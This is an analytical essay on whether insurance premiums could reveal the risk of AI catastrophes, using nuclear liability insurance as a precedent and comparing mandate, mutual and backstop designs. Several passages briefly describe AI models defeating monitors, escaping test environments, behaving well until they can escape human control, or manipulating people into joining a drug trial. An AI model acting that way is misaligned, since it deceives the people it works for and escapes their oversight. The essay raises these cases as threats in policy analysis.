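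Operators pay a premium in advance only for the first tier, about 3% of the total. They pay into the second tier only after an accident, and they owe the same amount per reactor however well it is run. This gives operators a reason to worry about each other's safety, but the second tier produces no price from which an outsider could infer the risk.

The insurers share the first tier through a pool. American Nuclear Insurers (2021) wrote in a letter that the pool is believed to be the only American seller of this cover, and that it insures every operating commercial power reactor. Unlike a cyber customer, a reactor operator therefore can't switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

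### Pricing one reactor

The pool employs engineers who inspect the plants. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* says that these inspections provide information for setting premiums and supplement those of the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. The pool uses the inspections to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the base premium.

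Trout, drawing on research by John Gudgel, reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with an INPO safety index that is usually confidential. He doesn't say how strong the correlation is. The correlation is still better evidence that insurers have information about individual firms than anything in cyber insurance, where few insurers inspect their customers. But the three organisations may agree because they notice the same visible faults, and there have been too few accidents to test whether the plants they rate badly are the most dangerous.

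An outsider would need to see a plant's rating factor, not just its premium, to judge how well it is run. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) reports that liability premiums for sites with one reactor ran from $273,000 to $750,000 a year. It attributes most of the variation to the reactor's size and to the number of people and the value of property nearby. A carelessly run plant in the countryside could therefore pay less than a carefully run one near a city.

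### Where the 1-in-400 figure comes from

The most cited evidence that nuclear insurers priced well is their estimate of the overall risk. Trout says a 1981 study of premiums found that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, known as the Rasmussen report, had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to Trout, later accident data showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

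The 1981 study is the one by Chernick and colleagues. The NRC had commissioned it to find out whether utilities could jointly insure the cost of dismantling a reactor after an accident. To estimate how often that would happen, the researchers worked backwards from the premiums of existing nuclear policies. Their formula, rearranged, is

P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

where P is the yearly chance of a major accident, R the premium, F the share of losses that come from major accidents, N the share of the premium spent on expenses, and S the insurer's payout for a major accident. A stands for everything else that affects the price, such as investment income and refunds.

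For liability cover, the average premium was $380,000, which left $266,000 after the researchers deducted 30% for expenses. They assumed that major accidents caused 99% of losses and that each would cost the pool between $73 million and $92.5 million. Before any adjustment for A, these figures imply a chance of a major accident between about 1 in 280 and 1 in 350. After adjusting for A and repeating the calculation for policies covering damage to the plant itself, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750. For two insurers owned by the utilities, the method gave results from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2,173. These results varied so widely because the insurers could demand extra money from members after an accident, which made the ordinary premium a poor guide to the risk.

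The 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000 estimates also describe different events. Chernick and colleagues were pricing accidents that would cost a liability insurer at least $25 million or wreck a plant, while the Rasmussen report's figure was for a core melt. Some accidents could meet the first definition without melting the core, so the two estimates could differ somewhat even if both were right.

### How the study treated loading

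To estimate expected loss from the premium, Chernick and colleagues adjusted for expenses, the interest that insurers earn before paying claims, and a scheme under which the pool refunds unused premiums after ten years. But they assumed that insurers added no extra charge for bearing risk. They warned that if insurers did add one, and it was not already part of the 30%, the estimated probability would be proportionally too high.

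They chose zero for three reasons. A total loss on both liability and property cover would have cost the pool's American members $230 million after reinsurance, about 4% of a year's profits for the large insurers they checked. In their 1979 annual reports, members often wrote more about hurricanes than about that year's Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. An earlier account of the pool's rates also suggested that the 30% already included 10 percentage points for profit, contingencies and catastrophes.

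Other evidence points to a larger charge. *Nuclear Energy*, a 1968 paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, remarked that after eleven good years "no one will deny this is risky business indeed". The surveys of actuaries found that insurers who feel that way usually charge for it. Wood reports that the pools' general manager said no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. In 1973 the pool charged exactly that for every million between $40 million and $95 million, so the price stayed flat even though a $90 million accident must be less likely than a $45 million one.

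The cost of capital could account for much of the premium. In 1981 the pool covered about 70 reactors, with a limit of $160 million. If its members had set aside enough for one full payout and wanted a 10% return, they would have needed $16 million a year, or about $229,000 per reactor. Only $37,000 of the $266,000 premium would then be expected loss, and at $92.5 million per accident the implied chance falls to about 1 in 2,500 per reactor per year. Large insurers with plenty of other business probably needed less capital than this, so the true figure could lie anywhere between that and the chance implied by treating the whole premium as expected loss.

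Suppose that a serious accident costs the pool $100 million and the premium leaves $250,000 after expenses. If the $250,000 equals the expected loss, the implied chance of an accident is 1 in 400. If it is five times the expected loss, the expected loss is $50,000 and the implied chance is 1 in 2,000. A multiple of five is not excessive, since every class of Beazley's 2025 cyber catastrophe bonds paid a higher one. But matching the Rasmussen report's 1 in 20,000 would require a multiple of 50. Loading could therefore explain much of the gap between the insurers' and the government's estimates, but probably not all of it.

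Chernick and colleagues listed four possible explanations for the gap: the Rasmussen report was biased, it counted different events, the insurers held a different opinion, or their own formula lacked a component of the premium. The last possibility hardly mattered for their purpose, because a new insurance pool would probably include the same component in its prices, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to estimate the probability of an accident from premiums.

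### What the accident record supports

The 1992 study that Trout cites as evidence of the insurers' accuracy does not mention insurers. It is a memo by Taylor (1992) to the NRC's chairman, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*. NRC staff looked at dangerous incidents at American reactors since 1969, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and estimated how likely each had been to end in core damage. They added up the probabilities for each year and divided by the number of reactor-years. This index fell substantially after the 1970s. Taylor trusted the trend but warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute level, partly because the staff had used generic data for many plants and left out earthquakes and floods. The memo is therefore not enough to show whether 1 in 400 or 1 in 20,000 was closer to the truth.

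A simple count of accidents is more useful. By early 1981, American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years and had one accident that ruined a plant, at Three Mile Island. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) gives a later total of about 3,840 reactor-years, still with only that one core-damage accident. The table compares these records with three possible accident rates, on the simplifying assumption that every reactor has the same constant risk.

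| Yearly chance per reactor | Accidents expected in 517 reactor-years | Chance of exactly one | Accidents expected in 3,840 reactor-years | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 1.3 | 35% | 9.6 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.26 | 20% | 1.9 | 28% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.03 | 2.5% | 0.19 | 16% |

In 1981 the record favoured the insurers' apparent figure of 1 accident in 400 reactor-years. But the premiums that Chernick and colleagues used were also from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers already knew about the accident that seemed to prove them right. Compared with the longer record of one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, the insurers' figure is almost ten times too high and the Rasmussen report's is about five times too low. Siu and colleagues put the plausible range for American plants between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,250, which includes the Rasmussen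 figure and excludes 1 in 400. The rate of 1 in 2,000, which assumes that premiums were five times expected losses, fits the longer record best.

Trout could reply that reactors became safer, so 1 in 400 was right for the plants of the 1970s. Taylor's memo offers some support for this. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes that made one important backup cooling system 5 to 100 times more reliable. Accident counts from other countries also fit the Rasmussen report less well. Siu and colleagues list estimates based on these counts that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, depending on which reactors and accidents the researchers included. Even the highest estimate is slightly below 1 in 400.

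The fairest test of the insurers is a price set before the Three Mile Island accident. At a 1973 licensing hearing for the plant, Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, used the price of the top layer of cover to infer a 1 in 1,700 chance of an accident costing at least $40 million. By the same method, Wood calculates a chance of about 1 in 1,060 for an accident the size of Three Mile Island, where insurers settled damage claims for $25 million. The Rasmussen report implied a chance of 1 in 33,000 for an accident that costly, but one happened after about 500 reactor-years.

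Wood concludes that the insurers' judgement was much better than the government's. One accident is weak evidence, but the insurers' prices did reflect a danger that the official study had nearly ruled out. Wood treats 1 in 1,700 as an upper bound on the chance, not as the insurers' estimate of it, because the bet they accepted would pay only if the chance was lower. Nuclear premiums therefore contained some price-level information, accurate to within perhaps a factor of ten, but almost no tail information, since no policy paid for damage above the coverage limit.

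### What AI insurers would have to copy

Nuclear insurers had several advantages that AI insurers lack. The simplest to copy is a firm limit on what the insurer can owe, which a law could set. According to Trout, the pool's limit has barely grown since 1957, adjusted for inflation, so its members have never had to price a full-scale disaster. An AI insurer with a similar limit could survive mistakes in its pricing.

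A licensing regulator for AI with its own inspectors would need legislation and scarce technical staff, but no scientific breakthrough. The NRC can inspect a plant without the operator's consent, and by 1992 its senior managers were meeting twice a year to pick out badly performing plants for extra attention. An AI insurer could check its own ratings against those of a similar AI regulator. Developers could also set up an equivalent of INPO, which once did more to expose a badly run utility than a surcharge would have. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how INPO took its ignored warnings to the utility's board and to the NRC, which led to the dismissal of two top executives.

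Engineering models of failure would be harder to build for AI. A reactor model breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each from the records of pumps, valves and generators. If two independent backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates in these models generally agree with operating experience. But the Rasmussen report analysed fires only briefly, and modellers added detailed fire scenarios after the Browns Ferry fire. Even in full studies from the 1980s, the high and low estimates for a single plant typically differed by a factor of ten or more.

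AI developers could test safeguards separately in the same way, for example by measuring how often a monitor misses a forbidden action and how often a model can break out of its test environment. But multiplying the two rates would be risky because, unlike a pump, a capable model or a person misusing one might search for the combination that defeats both safeguards.

Stable technology is the advantage of nuclear insurers that AI insurers are least likely to share. In 1981 the average American reactor had been running for six or seven years, and an engineer who inspected it could expect to find much the same machine the following year. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times within one policy year. Even if the law required an inspection before each release, the insurer would have only a few months' experience with each model unless developers slowed their releases.

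## How the design of a mandate would change what the premium says

The Price-Anderson Act made reactor operators buy insurance and settled who was liable for an accident, how much they could owe and who would pay the rest. Legislators writing a law on AI insurance would face the same choices, and those choices would largely determine how much outsiders could learn from the premiums.

A mandate mainly creates demand, because developers otherwise have little reason to insure against harm they could never pay for. Trout adds in his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent that even an overconfident developer would face a definite bill in the form of a premium. A mandate also helps insurers that want to make their customers safer, because in a voluntary market a customer whose risk has fallen may cancel its policy.

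Requiring companies to buy insurance does not give insurers loss records, capital or the willingness to sell it. American companies have mostly been free to decide whether to buy cyber insurance, so its history shows little about the effects of a mandate. Car and ship insurance are better guides. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. But car insurers had a steady supply of accidents to learn from and millions of customers to spread the cost over, and insurers of frontier AI developers would have neither.

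Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, though those tankers had not become more likely to spill oil. Iran's exports plummeted. If AI developers needed insurance to operate, an insurer's refusal to cover one could likewise reflect politics instead of danger.

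### Who wants compulsory AI insurance

Trout's 2024 paper proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developers would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap set by law.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for a mandate more than once. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory cover for AI agents and AI-related cyber risks, partly because many AI companies are start-ups that could not pay large damages. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme events.

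*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) presents insurance as an alternative to independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government would license to check developers' safety. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifier. Weil compares this to the way companies issuing securities could shop for a lenient credit-rating agency before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer would also depend on the developer for business, but it would lose money if it underestimated the developer's risk.

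Verification is further along in Congress than insurance is. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Weil thinks an amendment could add insurance. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they had been. Its list of key provisions does not include an insurance requirement. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

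These bills matter for premiums even though they do not mandate insurance. Under strict liability, an insurer has to estimate how likely a developer's model is to cause a catastrophe. Under the Illinois bill, it would also have to estimate how likely a court would be to find the developer reckless, so a low premium might only mean that the developer had published the right reports.

Trout sees a further problem with requiring proof of fault when one insurer covers the whole industry. Courts tend to judge a company's care against its competitors' normal practice. A safer developer would make the others look negligent, so a monopoly insurer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low.

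Strict liability can also make customers pay twice for the same protection. Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers, so customers pay once in their own premiums and again in the price of the product. This is a good reason not to extend strict liability to every AI mishap, but a weaker objection to a law confined to catastrophes, which would add far fewer claims.

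### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout (2025) compares two possible mandates.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small | Specified catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Catastrophe exclusions | Allowed | Banned |
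| Captives | Allowed | Banned |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | A high rating, such as an A from AM Best |

He expects insurers to compete for business under the broad mandate. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, make only a modest effort to estimate the remaining risk, and correct their prices as claims came in. If the law did not require insurers to be financially strong, some might undercut competitors with premiums too low to cover claims.

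Trout considers this design worse because it would do little to prevent catastrophes, but it would probably provide better information about everyday failures. Thousands of businesses would make claims every year, so insurers could learn fairly quickly whether their prices were right, as cyber insurers did after the ransomware surge.

Under the narrow mandate, insurers could not exclude the harms they fear most, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they could not safely wait for claims. The main obstacle is the supply of coverage. Insurers he consulted might cover a frontier developer for a few hundred million dollars, at a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail if the required coverage is much more than $500 million, which is a quarter of what his mandate would require.

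Someone also has to choose the limit. Weil (2026) says the government would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, so it would not need to judge which models are safe. But an earlier essay by Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, says regulators would have to estimate the most harm a particular system was likely to cause, which would probably require better ways of evaluating models. A law could avoid this by giving every frontier developer the same limit, as the American nuclear rules do for large reactors, but the limit would then contain no information about individual developers.

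### Who would sell the policy

Trout expects the largest developers to insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, if the law allows it. A captive has little reason to bargain with its owner over the price, and it is under less pressure than an ordinary insurer to be cautious. An ordinary insurer needs a good financial rating to attract customers, but a captive's only customer is its owner, which can tell it to take on more risk and accept a lower rating. Smaller developers would still have to pay prices set by outside insurers, so a large developer might report a much lower premium than a small one simply because it had set its own.

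If ordinary insurers will not sell enough cover and the law bans captives, someone has to create an insurer. Trout's first choice is a mutual owned by the developers. Trout and colleagues call this a group captive, but unlike one developer's captive, it is not controlled by a single company. Nuclear operators have a mutual as well as the pool that insures their liability. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* takes shipowners' mutual clubs as a model for insuring AI agents.

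Members of a mutual have a reason to challenge one another's risk estimates. Suppose five developers share the mutual's losses equally, and one pays $10 million a year less than its risk warrants. On average, this costs the other four $2 million a year each, so they would want to know how it had calculated its risk.

Members have much less reason to correct a mistake they all share. If all five underestimate the danger by half, each pays a lower premium and none gains an advantage over the others. A mutual also returns its surplus to members, so a developer that pays $50 million and gets $45 million back after several years with few claims has paid a net $5 million for its coverage. A mutual's premiums could therefore be a fairly good guide to which developers are riskier but a poor guide to how dangerous the industry is.

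Refusals to insure a developer would also be less informative. In Trout's account, the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much antitrust law but not from the rules against boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. It might admit a careless one to avoid a lawsuit. If it rejected one, outsiders would have to consider whether the members were worried about an accident or wanted to keep out a competitor.

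Trout's second choice is for the government to force insurers to sell cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share the same policies. He would use the threat of such a pool to encourage developers to form a mutual, because the pool would charge considerably more. The insurers setting its price would be outsiders with their own money at risk, but they would not have wanted the business and no competitor could undercut them, so the price might be too high. If a regulator controlled the price, the premium would partly reflect what officials thought developers should pay.

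### How much of the danger would reach the premium

Consider a developer with a 2% yearly chance of causing an ordinary loss of $50 million and a 0.2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Its expected harm is

0.02 × $50 million + 0.002 × $100 billion = $1 million + $200 million = $201 million a year.

The table shows how much of this an insurer would expect to pay under different policies, assuming the developer is liable for all the harm.

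| Policy | Expected payout per year | If the chance of disaster doubles |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, no exclusion | $201 million | $401 million |
| $2 billion limit, no exclusion | $5 million | $9 million |
| $100 million limit, no exclusion | $1.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Either limit, disaster excluded | $1 million | $1 million |
| $2 billion limit, disaster only | $4 million | $8 million |

Even the narrow mandate's $2 billion limit would leave nearly 98% of the expected harm out of the premium. With a $100 million limit, if the danger doubled, the expected payout would rise by only a sixth, and outsiders could easily attribute that increase to a few more chatbot lawsuits. If the policy excluded the danger, the expected payout would not change at all.

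A policy that covers only the disaster is more informative than one that also covers ordinary claims. Anyone who knew that the insurer expected to pay $4 million a year on a $2 billion policy could divide the first figure by the second and get the 0.2% chance. They could not do this with the combined policy, because they would not know how much of the $5 million was for ordinary claims. Even the separate policy would not show how large the disaster would be, because the expected payout would be $4 million whether the harm was $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion.

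Dividing the expected payout by the policy limit gives the probability of a catastrophe only if every claim is for the full limit. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Under a policy with that definition, a $4 million expected payout could mean a 0.4% chance of a loss just over $1 billion or a smaller chance of a larger one. To distinguish these cases, the policy could pay only when the harm exceeded $2 billion, or pay a fixed sum after any qualifying catastrophe.

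The premium is much harder to interpret than the expected payout. An insurer covering five such developers with independent risks might hold $2 billion of capital, enough to pay one full claim. If its investors wanted a 10% return on that capital, each developer would pay $44 million for the disaster policy before expenses, and only $4 million of that would be expected loss. If the chance of disaster doubled for all five, each premium would rise by less than a tenth, to $48 million. Outsiders could easily attribute that increase to a bad year for insurers.

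A mandate could solve this by requiring insurers to publish their expected losses as well as their prices. Weil proposes that insurers disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. An insurer could then be punished for publishing an annual risk of 0.2% while its own staff used 1%. Liability could not do much about an honest mistake, because five developers with a 0.2% risk each would cause about one disaster a century, which is too rare to reveal the error in time.

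Weil accepts that the most extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer, so it has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about harm beyond that point. He argues that insurance would still help, because the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better protection against model theft, also make catastrophes less likely. This may be true, but a developer with low ordinary losses may still not have a low chance of disaster. In the example, the developer could halve its ordinary losses and reduce its total expected harm by only 0.25%.

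### A government insurer that charges for risk

The $2 billion policy leaves $98 billion of the possible harm uninsured. With a 0.2% annual chance of disaster, the expected uninsured harm is $196 million a year. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure losses like these and charge developers according to their risk. The fee for each large training run would depend on the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a survey of experts, including the developers, would provide the probabilities.

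The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how other people will answer. The score for an answer depends on whether it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share of respondents giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose the survey asks whether the yearly chance of a certain disaster is above 0.1%. Respondents predict on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. With natural logarithms, a yes scores log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and a no scores log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so they can expect an honest answer to score well. This works only if they believe that most other respondents are answering honestly.

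Developers would have a strong reason to lie in the survey, because halving a 0.2% estimate could save a developer $98 million a year in the example. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, making sure most respondents are independent experts, and heavily fining collusion. He argues that the survey would be cheaper than government inspections and that developers could share what they knew about the risk without revealing their secrets.

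The fee would reflect the size of a disaster as well as its probability, unlike the premium on a policy with a low limit. Developers would pay it in advance, so it would affect them even if a disaster were too severe for anyone to collect compensation. But the survey rewards experts for giving surprisingly common answers, and they could all be wrong. They would keep their rewards even if they underestimated the danger, whereas an insurer that made the same mistake would eventually lose its own money. Outsiders would also learn nothing from the fee that they could not learn from the published survey and the government's estimate of the damage.

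The government's record of setting such fees is discouraging. Trout notes that when it sold extra liability cover to nuclear operators, it set each plant's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. An operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

### A federal backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI catastrophes but introduce it in stages. It prefers the layered nuclear system to the terrorism programme, which Trout and colleagues consider effectively a subsidy. In the version they sketch, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would cover losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay above that.

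Applied to the $100 billion disaster, with an industry pool of $20 billion, the layers would divide up the $200 million of expected harm like this:

| Who pays | Part of the disaster | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | First $0.5 billion | $1 million |
| Industry pool | Next $20 billion | $40 million |
| Government | Last $79.5 billion | $159 million |

Insurers would probably sell the first layer, which stops about where Trout expects supply to run out, but it would cover only half a percent of the expected harm. If developers paid into the pool only after a disaster, as nuclear operators do, nobody would have to price the second layer in advance. Weil likes this arrangement because each developer would have a stake in how careful its rivals were. With five developers, each would owe $4 billion after a full loss. They might therefore press one another for safety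 information, but the public would not necessarily see any of it.

The government's layer of coverage would have a price only if the government charged a fee. Trout (2026) argues that the government is exposed anyway, since it could not credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe, and that an explicit backstop would at least let it ask for something in return. Congress could ask for information by making the backstop available only to insurers that published their expected losses.

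CSIS warns that Congress would be guessing if it designed the backstop without loss data. It also wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who decides, to avoid years of litigation like the dispute over Merck's war exclusion. The definition would affect private premiums too, because insurers would have to charge for the possibility that the government would not pay if they were unsure that it would.

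### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would also let courts charge developers punitive damages for the risk they took when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Their injuries would be small compared with the harm that a system that deceives and coerces people might do elsewhere.

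This depends on having many near misses for each catastrophe. In the example, the damages must account for $98 billion of harm above the insurance limit. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the developer would have about two a year, and courts would need to add $98 million to each. If there were only 10, the developer would have one about every 50 years, and courts would need to add $9.8 billion to each. A developer that could pay no more than $2 billion in punitive damages would then face an expected cost of $40 million a year instead of $196 million. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that government approval of models may be necessary if near misses are rare.

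Near misses may be rarest for the most dangerous systems. As Weil says, a model that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a model would cause few near misses, so its developer would pay little in punitive damages when the danger was greatest.

Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. He also thinks that courts would produce erratic estimates of the risk, and that developers might find that spending on lawyers protects them better than spending on safety. A court would have to guess how many near misses there are per catastrophe, as would an insurer trying to turn a count of escapes into a probability.

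Still, near misses could make premiums more informative if the law allowed insurers to pay the damages. An insurer that faced two $98 million awards a year would soon have claims to test its prices against and a reason to study every escape. Trout's 2024 mandate could have a similar effect, because it would cover events that could easily have caused a catastrophe.

### Reporting and testing first

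The sceptics would start with data on AI incidents. CSIS reports that Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require this data in a standardized form instead of waiting for insurers to collect it. This is where the sceptics come closest to agreeing with the supporters of insurance. Trout and colleagues, a group of 37 authors that includes people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommend a voluntary, anonymous incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They would model it on an aviation system that removes identifying details from reports and gives those who file them some protection from enforcement. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of reports a year.

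CSIS would add compulsory reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, since companies have the most reason to hide those. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to share than cyber incidents, because a report that a model invented a medical code does not help an attacker. That is less true of the incidents most relevant to catastrophe. A report explaining how someone bypassed a model's protections against biological misuse might have to stay confidential, and insurers would then need special access to learn from it.

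Both sides also want someone other than the developer to test its systems, but they disagree about who. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to undergo outside audits. CSIS complains that neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence, and it favours licensed verifiers. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored CSIS's research. Weil would rather give the job to insurers, who could hire the same experts and would lose money if they got the risk wrong.

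Trout accepts that insurance cannot replace regulation. He also takes seriously the worry that successful private oversight would leave the government with too little expertise. He says even the sceptics agree that mutuals and specialized insurers can reduce losses. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether a mandate would create insurers like these, or ones more like the cyber insurers that priced by revenue and sector.

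Starting with reporting and testing would still allow a mandate later, and the results would help insurers set better prices. A regulator could also ask several experts or modelling companies to publish their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, without requiring anyone to buy insurance. A mandate would add an estimate from an insurer that stood to lose money by being wrong, though it would lose at most $2 billion in the $100 billion disaster.
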